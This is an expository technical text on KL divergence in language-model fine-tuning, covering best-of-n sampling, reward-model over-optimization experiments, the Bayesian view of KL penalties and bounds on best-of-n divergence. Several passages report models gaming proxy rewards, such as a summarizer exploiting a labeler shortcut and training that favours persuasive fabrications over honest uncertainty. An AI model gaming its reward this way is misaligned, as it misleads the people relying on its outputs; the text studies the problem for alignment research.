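Nakano and colleagues had no true reward to put into this average. They used scores from a second reward model, trained on separate comparisons, because the model used to pick an answer tends to score it too high. The predictions matched human preferences well for n up to 64. Nakano and colleagues expected the predictions to become too optimistic for much larger n, as selection began to favor answers that the second model also scored too high.

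### How many nats of optimization

In an April 2022 post for OpenAI, Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao used these tools to describe over-optimization in general. They describe any optimization of a proxy reward with two numbers. The average true reward of the new distribution measures how well the optimization worked, and its KL divergence from the base distribution measures "how much optimization we have done".

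In their example, someone draws samples from the base model until one falls into a set S, and keeps that one. As with STaR's filter on correct answers, the KL divergence is exactly −ln P(S), where P(S) is the probability that a single sample falls into S. Since the search takes 1/P(S) draws on average, the divergence is the logarithm of the expected number of draws. Halving P(S) doubles that number and adds ln 2 nats, or one bit, to the divergence, whatever S contains.

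The relation also gives a minimum divergence for models trained in other ways. If all of a model's outputs fall in S, its divergence is at least −ln P(S), because changing the relative probabilities of outputs within S only adds to it. So if a model has a divergence of 10 nats, its outputs can't all fall in a set that the base model would hit less than once in about 22,000 tries.

A large divergence does not guarantee that the model has learned any useful selection. If the letter-writing model from the opening example learned to start every letter with a phrase that the base model used once in a thousand letters, and changed in no other way, its divergence would be 6.9 nats. This is more than the best of 1,000 drafts would give, but the letters might be no better.

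Hilton and Gao considered best-of-n suitable only for small amounts of optimization, because its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In tasks such as summarization, they could typically reach about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before the true reward began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples per prompt to reach the same divergence. By the formula, matching the over-optimized summarizer's 250 nats would take about 10¹⁰⁹ samples per prompt.

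They add that "not all nats are equal". They found that best-of-n made better use of each nat than reinforcement learning at small divergences, but required far more computation at large ones. Stiennon and colleagues had reported something similar two years earlier. When a PPO model and a best-of-n procedure reached the same average reward, labelers judged their summaries similar in quality, but the PPO model was farther from the starting model.

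This is a problem for anyone who wants to infer the amount of selection from a trained model. Putting a PPO model's divergence into the formula and solving for n would overestimate n, because some of that divergence did not increase reward. The size of the error depends on how reward rises with divergence under each method. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this later that year.

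### Training as Bayesian inference

A month after Hilton and Gao's post, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) gave the KL penalty a theoretical justification in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Without the penalty, the model that maximizes reward writes the highest-scoring output every time. They call this distribution collapse, and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward model and perfect exploration.

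With the penalty, the ideal model is the tilted distribution, whose formula has the same form as Bayes' rule. Bayesian inference starts with a prior probability for each possibility, multiplies it by how well that possibility fits the evidence, and rescales the results to get the posterior. Here the base model is the prior, exp(r/β) takes the place of the fit to the evidence, and the tilted distribution is the posterior. In the earlier two-output example, the base model's odds of A to B are 1 to 1, and exp(r/β) is 9 times as large for A as for B, so the posterior odds are 9 to 1.

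Writing p* for the tilted distribution, a little algebra turns the training objective into

(average of r over outputs of p) − β · KL(p ‖ q) = β · ln Z(x) − β · KL(p ‖ p*)

The first term on the right does not depend on p, so maximizing the penalized reward is the same as minimizing the divergence from p*. Statisticians call this variational inference, which means fitting an adjustable distribution to a posterior that they can write down but not sample from directly.

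A developer can also sample from the posterior without any training. They draw an output from the base model, keep it with a probability proportional to exp(r/β), and otherwise discard it and draw again. The kept outputs follow the tilted distribution exactly. In the example, keeping every A and one in nine Bs gives the 90/10 split. Korbak and colleagues class filtering as sampling-based inference. On this view, filtering and KL-regularized training are two ways to reach the same distribution.

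The example also shows where Hilton and Gao's rule stops being exact. The sampler needs 1.8 draws on average, and ln 1.8 is 0.59, but the divergence of the 90/10 model is only 0.37 nats. The divergence equals the logarithm of the expected number of draws when the filter always accepts or always rejects a given output. It is smaller when the filter accepts some outputs only part of the time. Best-of-n compares each output with the others in its batch, so it is neither kind of filter, and researchers worked out its relation to the tilted distribution only later.

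Korbak and colleagues argue that the main benefit of the Bayesian view is separating the choice of a target distribution from its approximation. Either step can fail on its own. Ziegler and colleagues' copying summarizer had a bad target, because the reward model had learned the labelers' shortcut. The gap between their PPO runs and the best possible reward reflects poor approximation. Measuring the divergence from the base model does not show which failure occurred.

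Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had found that reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training. Korbak and colleagues say that their account does not yet explain why. It also gives little guidance on choosing β.

More recent work questions how much diversity the penalty preserves. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, from 2026, shows that under common settings the target distribution itself concentrates on one high-reward region, so even a perfect training algorithm would lose diversity. The tilted formula makes this plausible. With β = 0.05, a reward lead of one point multiplies an output's relative probability by e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. When two correct answers have the same reward, the formula keeps the base model's odds between them, so an answer that was 100 times rarer stays 100 times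 rarer.

### One best answer or a spread

When Korbak presented the argument on an online forum, Paul Christiano, a co-author of both OpenAI papers on the KL penalty, agreed that separating the target from the method was useful, but he disagreed about the target. He wrote that in practice developers should often aim for a model with no randomness, which gives the output that looks best given the information it has. If someone wants ten varied samples, he argued, the reward should include variety directly. Staying close to the original distribution seemed to him "more of a hack". He valued the KL penalty mainly because it keeps a model exploring during training and slows its changes enough for the reward model to keep up.

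Korbak and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They argue that a full distribution is useful even when the user wants one answer, because it shows how uncertain the model is. They add that a model's single most probable output is often poor. The second point doesn't answer Christiano, who wanted the output with the highest reward, which may have a low probability under the base model.

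Another participant in the discussion doubted that people would ever give reliable feedback on something as difficult as whether a model is telling the truth. If they can't, staying close to existing text is an important protection against optimizing for bad feedback. Much of the disagreement is about how far developers can trust the reward. There is little reason to keep the base model's other answers if the reward is exactly right, but when it may be wrong, the base model's probabilities are a second source of information about what a sensible answer looks like.

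Divergence would also be a poor measure of selection for Christiano's ideal model. A model that always gives the same answer y to a prompt x has a divergence of −ln q(y|x), which is the answer's surprisal under the base model. If a 100-token answer has an average surprisal of one nat per token, the divergence is 100 nats. An answer twice as long would typically give about twice the divergence, even if both involved the same amount of selection.

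Hilton took a more practical view in the same discussion. He expected that with the small amounts of optimization then in use, any reasonable method of raising reward while limiting change to the model could work. A well-tuned PPO run could even work without the KL penalty, because PPO already limits how much the model changes at each step. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) takes a similar position. It cites the Bayesian result as a reason to think that training with a penalty might amount to conditioning the original model on good behavior, but notes that in practice an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training at a chosen divergence.

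Some developers now train without a KL penalty but still measure the KL divergence. *Lecture 10* of the course based on Lambert's RLHF Book shows a GRPO run on OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, with the penalty coefficient β set to zero. Over about a million training episodes, the reward climbed while the divergence from the base model rose at first and then fluctuated.

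## Reinforcement learning and best-of-n compared at equal KL, 2022

Hilton and Gao wrote in OpenAI's April 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's law* that best-of-n used KL divergence more efficiently than reinforcement learning when the divergence was small. That October, they and John Schulman published detailed measurements. They optimized the same kind of proxy reward with both methods and tracked the true reward as the model diverged from its starting point.

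### A reward model in place of people

Detecting a small difference in true reward between two models takes many human judgments, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. They called its score the gold reward. To make training data, they took 100,000 pairs of outputs and always marked the one with the higher gold reward as preferred. They set aside 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, which ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

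Most experiments started from a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human demonstrations to follow instructions. Gao and colleagues raised its proxy reward with either PPO or best-of-n, then measured the gold reward of the results. They ran PPO without a KL penalty, except in one experiment that tested the penalty.

In one example, a proxy reward model with 12 million parameters selected among answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole and had a gold reward of 0.55, higher than the sponge. The gold model makes mistakes too, and these experiments measure only how far a proxy departs from its gold model, not how far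 the gold model departs from what people want.

### Two curves

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward R against d, the square root of the KL divergence. The square root is a natural choice because KL behaves like a squared distance. Moving a bell curve by m standard deviations, for example, produces a divergence of m²/2 nats. With the base model's average reward set to zero, these formulas fitted the results:

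best-of-n: R = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β · ln d)

The numbers α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Broadly, α describes how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β describes how strongly over-optimization reduces it.

Under the best-of-n formula, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the base model's level at twice that d, or four times the KL. Under the reinforcement-learning formula, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to the base model's level at 7.4 times the peak's KL. The second formula can't be right very close to the base model, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues tried versions without this defect, but these either predicted new data worse or needed an extra parameter.

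The researchers chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. It predicted the results well when they later ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. They also checked the reinforcement-learning formula by fitting it to small divergences and extrapolating, but this is a weaker test because they had already seen the results at larger divergences when they chose the formula.

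Larger proxy reward models did predictably better. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α worked for every proxy size, while β fell smoothly as the proxies grew. Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, but above that, more comparisons helped. Training on four times as many comparisons improved the gold reward substantially, while going over the same comparisons four times made no difference to it.

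A larger base model, with 6 billion parameters, started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL as the smaller model's. For a given method, KL consistently indicated where over-optimization began.

### How each method spends KL

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain in gold reward, and more KL before over-optimization began.

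Best-of-n always samples from the base model, and doubling n adds at most 0.69 nats of KL. Each PPO step starts where the previous one ended, and without a penalty the KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Gao and colleagues calculated the best-of-n divergences from the formula in n instead of measuring them. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) notes that this formula is an upper bound for language models, so any error would have overstated best-of-n's KL and can't explain the gap between the methods.

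Reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against the proxy reward instead of KL. Reinforcement learning initially needed a slightly larger rise in proxy reward to match best-of-n's gold reward, but it reached a higher peak. The proxy reward may therefore measure the amount of optimization better than KL does. However, it is of little use to outsiders, who would need the developers' reward model to calculate it.

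In the experiment on the KL penalty, the gold reward depended only on the model's KL from its starting point, regardless of the penalty's strength. A stronger penalty made the model settle earlier on the same curve, much like stopping training early. It also raised the proxy reward at a given KL but did not measurably raise the gold reward, so the penalized runs looked better on the proxy than they were. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might be sensitive to the training settings.

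"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" concluded that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between different algorithms. One reason is that some changes to a model are unrelated to the reward, so they add KL without raising either the proxy or the gold reward. An example would be a habit of opening every letter with the same rare phrase.

A well-aimed change can alter a model's behavior substantially with little KL divergence. Suppose training raises the probability of one dangerous answer from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 and lowers the probabilities of all other answers in proportion. The divergence is only 0.014 nats, less than a tenth of what best-of-2 produces, but users see the dangerous answer ten times as often.

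### Noise and breakdown

Gao and colleagues distinguish two main ways in which a proxy can mislead. The milder one is noise. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus an independent random error, and both are normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy reward then selects partly for good outputs and partly for lucky errors, in proportion to their variances:

expected gain in gold reward = gain in proxy reward × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(error))

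If the variances are equal, half of the gain in proxy reward is real. The gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy reward, but it never falls.

The gold reward fell in the experiments, so noise of this kind can't be the whole explanation. The researchers mostly attribute the fall to outputs unlike anything in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. They link noise to the α term in their formulas, and the proxy's failure on unfamiliar outputs mainly to the β term.

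The distinction matters for developers who collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model as they go. If k rounds each cover a distance d/k, and α and β stay the same, the reinforcement-learning formula gives a total of

R = d · (α − β · ln d + β · ln k)

Using four rounds instead of one would add 1.39 · β · d to the gold reward. Retraining recovers some of the reward lost to the breakdown, but none of the reward lost to noise. The calculation assumes that distances add up from round to round, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

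### Thirty nats of training or the best of ten trillion

In December 2022 the comparison came up in a wider argument on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the 2018 paper on amplification, wrote in *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”* (Buck, 2022) that RLHF did not seem worse than prompting or filtering for getting a model to use its abilities helpfully.

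David Dalrymple, who posts as davidad, disagreed. People tend to approve of an impressive fabrication more than of "I don't know". He argued that ordinary text that sounds well reasoned also tends to be coherent and consistent with other information. A filter preserves that connection because it only picks among texts the model already writes, while reinforcement learning pushes the model to break that connection.

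Erik Jenner was not sure that filtering was safer. He wrote that very strong filtering can break the connection too, and wondered whether it only seems safe because nobody can filter that hard in practice. Lawrence Chan, posting as LawrenceC, wrote that reinforcement learning often finds sentences with a cross-entropy of 30 nats or more under the base model, but nobody will ever take the best of exp(30) samples (about ten trillion). He added that the best of exp(30) was not clearly safe either.

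Jenner replied that 30 nats of RLHF could still be worse than best-of-exp(30), because training might reach an equally high score in a different way. He illustrated this with two correlated, normally distributed quantities, X and Y. Picking the pair with the highest X out of 1,000 usually also gives a high Y, but changing the distribution so that a typical X is that high may not raise Y at all.

To put numbers on his example, let X be people's approval of an output and Y its quality. Both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.5, so an extra point of approval goes with an extra half point of quality on average. If training moves the mean of X by a and the mean of Y by b, and changes nothing else, the divergence is

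KL = (a² − ab + b²) / 1.5

| Change | Gain in approval | Gain in quality | KL, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the best of 1,000 by approval | 3.24 | 1.62 | 5.9 |
| Shift both means in line with the correlation | 3.24 | 1.62 | 5.25 |
| Shift approval only | 3.24 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Shift both means equally | 3.24 | 3.24 | 7.0 |

Raising approval without quality produces a KL divergence of 7.0 nats, 1.75 more than raising both in line with the correlation. KL therefore reflects some of the damage, but a higher KL isn't enough to identify it. The divergence is also 7.0 nats for a model whose quality rose by the full 3.24 points, and for one that shifted in line with the correlation but also picked up a harmless habit, moving 1.87 standard deviations on some unrelated trait.

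By the same arithmetic, the best of exp(30) samples in this example gains about 7.4 points of approval and 3.7 of quality. Training with a KL of 30 nats gains slightly more, 7.7 and 3.9, if it raises approval and quality in line with their correlation. If it raises approval alone, it gains 6.7 points of approval and no quality.

Jenner said he was unsure which kind of change RLHF makes. Buck pointed out that the ideal result of training with a KL penalty is the tilted distribution, and saw no general reason to expect it to be worse than best-of-n. The example supports Buck, because weighting every output by exp(X/β), with β ≈ 0.31, produces exactly the shift in the table's second row, which gains 3.24 points of approval with the fewest nats of KL divergence. The ideal offers less protection if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, a case that Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study in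 *Catastrophic Goodhart*.

In practice, reinforcement learning can also fall short of the theoretical optimum. Sam Marks, working with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, described a model with three internal parts, one geared toward outputs that are both true and persuasive, one toward only true outputs, and one toward only persuasive outputs. If training can change only how much weight each part gets, rewarding persuasiveness may shift all the weight to the third part, whereas filtering the original model's outputs would still favor true ones. Paul Christiano replied that the result depends on the model's limited abilities, since it can't produce the distribution that the filter selects. Marks doubted that his example explained the over-optimization seen in practice, because best-of-n over-optimizes too.

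Buck cited the best evidence available to them, Gao and colleagues' comparison of gold and proxy rewards. If PPO had raised the proxy reward mainly by breaking the proxy's connection with quality, PPO's gold reward should have been much lower than best-of-n's at the same proxy reward. The two gold rewards were similar, although Chan noted that the PPO models were much farther from the base model. Much of the extra KL seems to have come from changes that neither raised nor lowered the gold reward.

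### Replications with other models and methods

The models in these experiments date from 2022 or earlier and are much weaker than current ones. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the work with openly available models: a base model with 1.4 billion parameters, proxies with 7 million to 1.3 billion, and a gold model with 7 billion. They ran best-of-n up to n = 12,500, or about 8.4 nats, which took around 700 hours of GPU time. The curves followed the same trends, but the fall in gold reward under best-of-n was hard to see until they flipped 25% of the preference labels to imitate human disagreement. In 2024, *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* reproduced the rise and fall in gold reward under PPO with another family of models.

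In Coste and colleagues' experiments with noisy labels, a KL penalty alone could prevent over-optimization, but only when it was strong enough to noticeably lower performance. Training several proxy reward models and lowering the reward for outputs on which they disagreed worked better, and a KL penalty one-twentieth as strong was then enough.

The paper by Coste and colleagues also shows how the method of estimating KL can distort a comparison. They used the formula in n for best-of-n and averaged half the square of the log-likelihood ratio for PPO, and they warn that the two KL scales differ. The PPO estimator fluctuates less than the ordinary one and is close to the true KL when a model has barely changed, but it can be far off after larger changes. For the approval-only shift in the table above, it would give 31.5 nats, while the true divergence is 7.0.

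Over-optimization also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) treats β times the log-likelihood ratio as the reward, and trains the model so that these implied rewards predict people's recorded choices. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They trained models of three sizes, from 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters, with seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

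With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. Models with a weak KL constraint often performed best after training on only a quarter of the data. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. A quadratic curve in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula, so the shape of such a curve is weak evidence of which method produced it. *RePO* (2025) reports a good fit for another method with the average reward margin in place of KL.

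Rafailov and colleagues suggest that these methods go wrong because the recorded choices are consistent with too many different policies. Suppose there are three possible outputs, and two people disagree about which of the first two is better. DPO's loss is then lowest when training changes the probabilities of those two by the same factor. Splitting all the probability evenly between them achieves this, but so does moving almost all of it to the third output, which nobody has judged. If the base model gave each output a third of the probability, the divergence would be 0.41 nats for the even split and nearly 1.10 for the move to the third output, even though nobody had expressed a preference for that output.

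Despite Gao and colleagues' advice, researchers still compare methods at equal KL. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) treated KL as a common budget. They used the same loss function, IPO, both online, with new samples from the model during training, and offline, with a fixed set of comparisons. Online training generally did better at the same KL. Its best result was also better on all four tasks, which is the stronger finding because it doesn't depend on the KL at which each method peaks. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) makes the same kind of plot for a new algorithm and PPO, and finds the two almost indistinguishable.

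Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, returned to best-of-n with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They also proved a limit on what any method can gain. If the true reward is normally distributed with standard deviation σ under the base model, a model with divergence K can raise its average by at most

gain ≤ σ · √(2K)

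The proof shows that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t, then picks the t that makes this smallest. A small divergence therefore rules out a large average gain. In the two-normals example, the shift in line with the correlation reaches the limit for approval exactly, since √(2 × 5.25) = 3.24. Best-of-1,000 falls slightly short of its limit of 3.44.

The amount of preference data also limits the gain. With M comparisons, a fraction p of them relevant to each prompt, the gain is at most σ · √(2 ln(1 + 2pM)), however far the model moves. Even if every comparison were relevant to every prompt, 300,000 of them would allow only the gain possible at a KL of about 13.3 nats. In the experiments, the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached grew roughly with the square root of ln M, as the theory predicts, although for the smallest proxy a straight line in ln M fitted almost equally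 well. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and an approximation to the tilted distribution that reweights samples from the base model. They left trained models to future work, so their experiments extend only the best-of-n half of the 2022 comparison.

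## The formula shown to be an upper bound, 2024 to 2025

From 2020 on, researchers treated ln n − (n − 1)/n as the exact KL divergence between best-of-n and the base model. In January 2024, Beirami and colleagues disproved this with a small counterexample and proved that the formula is an upper bound for language models. They presented the work at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2025.

### Two equally likely outputs

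The example is the earlier two-output model, with a chooser who always prefers the same output. The worse output wins with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the divergence is

KL = ln 2 − h(1/2ⁿ), where h(x) = −x · ln x − (1 − x) · ln(1 − x)

As n grows, the second term vanishes and the divergence approaches ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. Beirami and colleagues also plotted models with 10 to 10,000 equally likely outputs and found that the divergence levels off once n is about as large as the number of outputs.

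| n | Formula, in nats | Exact value, 2 equally likely outputs | Exact value, 10 equally likely outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.69 | 1.73 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.69 | 2.29 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.69 | 2.30 |

With two outputs, 16 drafts almost always include the better one. Drawing another thousand changes nothing, because the chooser already has what they want.

### The exact probabilities

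Suppose that the model has a finite number of possible outputs and that no two have the same score. Let F(y) be the probability that a fresh output from the base model scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. The best of n drafts scores no higher than y exactly when all n do, which has probability F(y)ⁿ. Subtracting the cases in which all n score strictly lower leaves the probability that y itself wins:

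probability that best-of-n returns y = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

In another of Beirami and colleagues' examples, a model has three outputs, with probabilities of 30%, 60% and 10% from worst to best. With n = 4, the expression gives:

| Output | Base model | Best of four | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 30% | 0.8% | 0.03 |
| Middle | 60% | 64.8% | 1.08 |
| Best | 10% | 34.4% | 3.44 |

The divergence is 0.45 nats, while the formula gives 0.64.

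The middle output shows where the difference comes from. The derivation of the formula gives an output at quantile u the likelihood ratio n · uⁿ⁻¹. The middle output covers all the quantiles from 0.3 to 0.9, and over that range the ratio would rise from 0.11 to 2.92. But a single text can have only one likelihood ratio, and the middle output gets the average over its range, 1.08. Averaging removes variation in the ratio, and KL divergence measures exactly that kind of variation, so it can only fall. (Formally, t · ln t is a convex function of t.) Adding up the losses over all outputs gives the theorem:

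KL(best-of-n ‖ base model) ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

The bound holds for every prompt, so it also holds for an average over prompts. Earlier plots of reward against KL that used the formula therefore never made best-of-n look better than it was. Later papers have adopted the correction. For example, *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses the formula only as an upper bound.

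### When drafts repeat

The size of the gap between the formula and the true divergence depends on how often the base model repeats itself. Beirami and colleagues prove that

gap ≤ 2n(n − 1) · Σ q(y|x)²

The sum is the probability that two independent drafts are identical. If that probability is one in a million, the gap for n = 16 is at most 0.0005 nats, so the formula is nearly exact. It is usually this accurate for a letter of several hundred words. But the bound grows with the square of n, so for the same model at n = 1,000 it is 2 nats, which guarantees very little.

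The gap is large when the base model often writes the chooser's favorite output. If that output has base probability ε, a model that always wrote it would have a divergence of ln(1/ε), and best-of-n can't exceed this value. When nε is much larger than 1, the gap is therefore about ln(nε) − 1. With ε = 0.1 and n = 1,000, the gap is 3.6 nats, which matches the table of equally likely outputs.

Short factual answers are the obvious practical case where the formula overstates the divergence. Beirami and colleagues tested four hand-picked prompts on Gemma 9B IT, a Google model trained to follow instructions. They scored each output by its log-probability under the model itself, so the chooser preferred the most predictable answer. For prompts with little variety in their answers, such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was well above the divergence even at n of about 20. Results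 were similar when the chooser preferred shorter answers. These tests show that the problem occurs with a real model and modest values of n, but four hand-picked prompts can't show how common it is in ordinary use.

Divergence can also stall and then start rising again as n grows. In one constructed example, there are five possible outputs. The best has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the other four are equally likely. Best-of-20 nearly always returns the second-best output, with a divergence of 1.37 nats. Best-of-100 has a divergence of 1.41 nats, so measuring divergence alone would hardly distinguish the two, although the formula rises from 2.05 to 3.62. The divergence climbs substantially again only when n reaches the thousands and the drafts begin to include the rare best output.

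### Estimating the true divergence

The exact expression requires the rank and probability of every possible output, which nobody has for a real language model. Beirami and colleagues therefore propose an estimator that needs only n and ε, where ε now stands for the base model's probability for the output that won:

d(ε) = (1 − ε)ⁿ · [ln n + (n − 1) · ln(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + [1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ] · ln([1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ] / ε)

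The estimate assumes that the winner is the best output the model could write. Under that assumption, the second term is the winner's exact contribution to the divergence. The first term covers everything ranked lower, as if none of those outputs could be drawn twice. A developer runs best-of-n many times, looks up the base probability of each winner, and averages the results.

When the base model almost never produces the winner, d(ε) is practically equal to the old formula. In the two-output example, ε is always 1/2, and with n = 16 the estimator gives 0.693 nats, which matches the true value to three decimals.

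If ε is the probability of the best possible output, d(ε) is a proven upper bound. But the developer sees only the winner, which may be a different output. Beirami and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that the average of d(ε) over winners is still an upper bound. Tens of thousands of randomly generated tests supported the conjecture. The estimate can vary a lot when a rare, excellent output turns up in only some batches.

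The estimator also assumes that the chooser always picks the highest-ranked draft. It corrects for repeated drafts but not for careless choices.

### A second proof, for ties and continuous outputs

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, reached the same bound by a route that needs fewer assumptions. The proof starts from random numbers with an exponential distribution, the distribution of waiting times for events that occur at a constant rate:

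1. An increasing function can turn such a number into a reward with the same distribution as the base model's rewards. Because the function preserves order, it also turns the largest of n such numbers into the best of n rewards.
2. The largest of n exponential numbers has a KL divergence of exactly ln n − (n − 1)/n from a single one. The substitution u = 1 − e⁻ˣ turns the calculation into the integral over quantiles that produced the original formula.
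3. Applying the same transformation to two distributions can never increase the KL divergence between them. This is the data-processing inequality. Turning exponential numbers into rewards, and rewards into texts, therefore leaves the divergence the same or makes it smaller.

The last step allows different texts to have the same score, as long as the score is enough to reconstruct how the texts are distributed. Breaking ties at random meets this condition. The proof also covers continuous outputs, such as those of image generators that don't round their results. For these, the formula is exact if every output has its own score and the scores vary continuously.

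The argument works for other measures of difference too. For KL divergence in the reverse direction, weighted by the base model's probabilities, the upper bound is

KL(base model ‖ best-of-n) ≤ n − 1 − ln n

The KL divergence of the base model from the best-of-n distribution, KL(base ‖ best-of-n), is 1.6 nats for n = 4, 12.2 for n = 16 and 58.8 for n = 64. It grows fast because best-of-n makes poor outputs extremely rare, while the base model still writes them often.

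The reverse divergence can preserve information about n that the usual divergence loses. In the two-output example, the usual divergence is 0.69 nats for both 16 and 64 drafts, whereas the reverse divergence is 4.9 nats for 16 and 21.5 for 64. But this difference depends on how rarely the selected model writes the worse output. With n = 16, the worse output wins once in 65,536 picks, so a training set of 10,000 picks would probably contain no example of it. A model trained on those picks has no good way to learn the right probability, so its reverse divergence would depend more on the training method than on n.

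Mroueh also derived the limit on the gain in reward that Aouad and colleagues later used, σ · √(2 · KL). It holds for any base model whose rewards have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Replacing the KL divergence with the best-of-n formula gives a limit on the gain from best-of-n. With four drafts, the limit is 1.13 standard deviations, and the actual gain for normally distributed rewards is 1.03.

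### A ceiling for every chooser

Both proofs apply to a chooser who always keeps the highest-scoring draft. But people skim, change their minds and disagree with each other, and some may prefer the worst draft. A short derivation extends the bound to all such choosers.

Take any set of outputs, and let p be the probability that a single draft from the base model belongs to it. The chooser can keep an output from the set only if at least one of the n drafts belongs to it. So, whatever the chooser's method,

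probability that the pick is in the set ≤ 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The right-hand side of the inequality is never more than np, so choosing among n drafts can't make any output more than n times as likely as before. Applying the inequality to the outputs outside the set shows that the set keeps a probability of at least pⁿ, which is the chance that all n drafts belong to it and the chooser has to pick one of them.

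The bound on KL divergence takes one more step. Arrange the outputs along a line from 0 to 1, with the highest likelihood ratio first, and give each output a length equal to its base probability. Let ℓ(s) be the likelihood ratio at position s, and let m(s) = n(1 − s)ⁿ⁻¹ be the ratio that a perfectly consistent chooser would produce if drafts never repeated. Up to any position p, the area under m is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. By the inequality above, the area under ℓ is never larger. (The inequality applies directly where one output ends and the next begins. Between those points the area under ℓ grows in a straight line while the area under m follows a concave curve, so the order can't reverse.) Both areas reach 1 at the end of the line. Then

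∫ m · ln m ds ≥ ∫ m · ln ℓ ds ≥ ∫ ℓ · ln ℓ ds

The first inequality holds because the KL divergence of m from ℓ can't be negative. The second holds because ln ℓ never rises along the line, and m puts at least as much of its weight near the front as ℓ does. The left side equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, and the right side is the divergence of the picks from the base model. So, for any chooser,

KL(picks ‖ base model) ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

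This derivation agrees with the published results where they overlap. For a consistent chooser, it reproduces Beirami and colleagues' theorem, with equality in the continuous case that Mroueh identified. In *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, Block and Polyanskiy (2023) studied how many samples someone needs to imitate a target distribution by picking one of them. They proved the n-fold limit on likelihood ratios for selection rules that depend on the drafts "in any way". That limit alone bounds the KL divergence by ln n, and this derivation lowers that bound by (n − 1)/n, or almost one nat when n is large.

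The ceiling doesn't depend on what the chooser knows or wants. Someone who always keeps the worst draft reaches the same ceiling as someone who always keeps the best, as long as drafts don't repeat. The ceiling applies only if the base model writes the n drafts independently, n is fixed in advance, and the chooser keeps a draft without editing it. If the woman with the letter to her landlord rewrites a paragraph before sending it, the company's training data can contain text that none of the drafts included, and the ceiling no longer applies.

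It also fails if she keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough. Beirami and colleagues analyze this procedure under the name "rewind-and-repeat". If a fraction w of drafts meets her standard, the divergence is ln(1/w), the same result that Hilton and Gao gave for sampling until an output falls into a chosen set. Beirami and colleagues add a way to estimate it from the number of attempts alone. If she accepts the Mth draft, the estimate is

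1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(M − 1)

or zero if she accepts the first. Accepting the fifth draft gives 2.08 nats. A single estimate is very rough, but for a fixed prompt and standard the average over many repetitions is exactly right. A service could therefore estimate this kind of selection from its logs without looking up a single token probability. If her standard varies from draft to draft, the average is still ln(1/w), but the true divergence is smaller.

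### Choosers who waver

How far a chooser falls below the ceiling depends on how consistent they are. The following values are for four drafts from a model that never repeats itself, where the ceiling is 0.64 nats:

| How the chooser picks | KL divergence, in nats |
|---|---|
| Always the best draft | 0.64 |
| Always the worst draft | 0.64 |
| The best draft nine times in ten, otherwise any of the four at random | 0.49 |
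| Best, second, third and worst draft 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time | 0.06 |
| Always at random | 0 |

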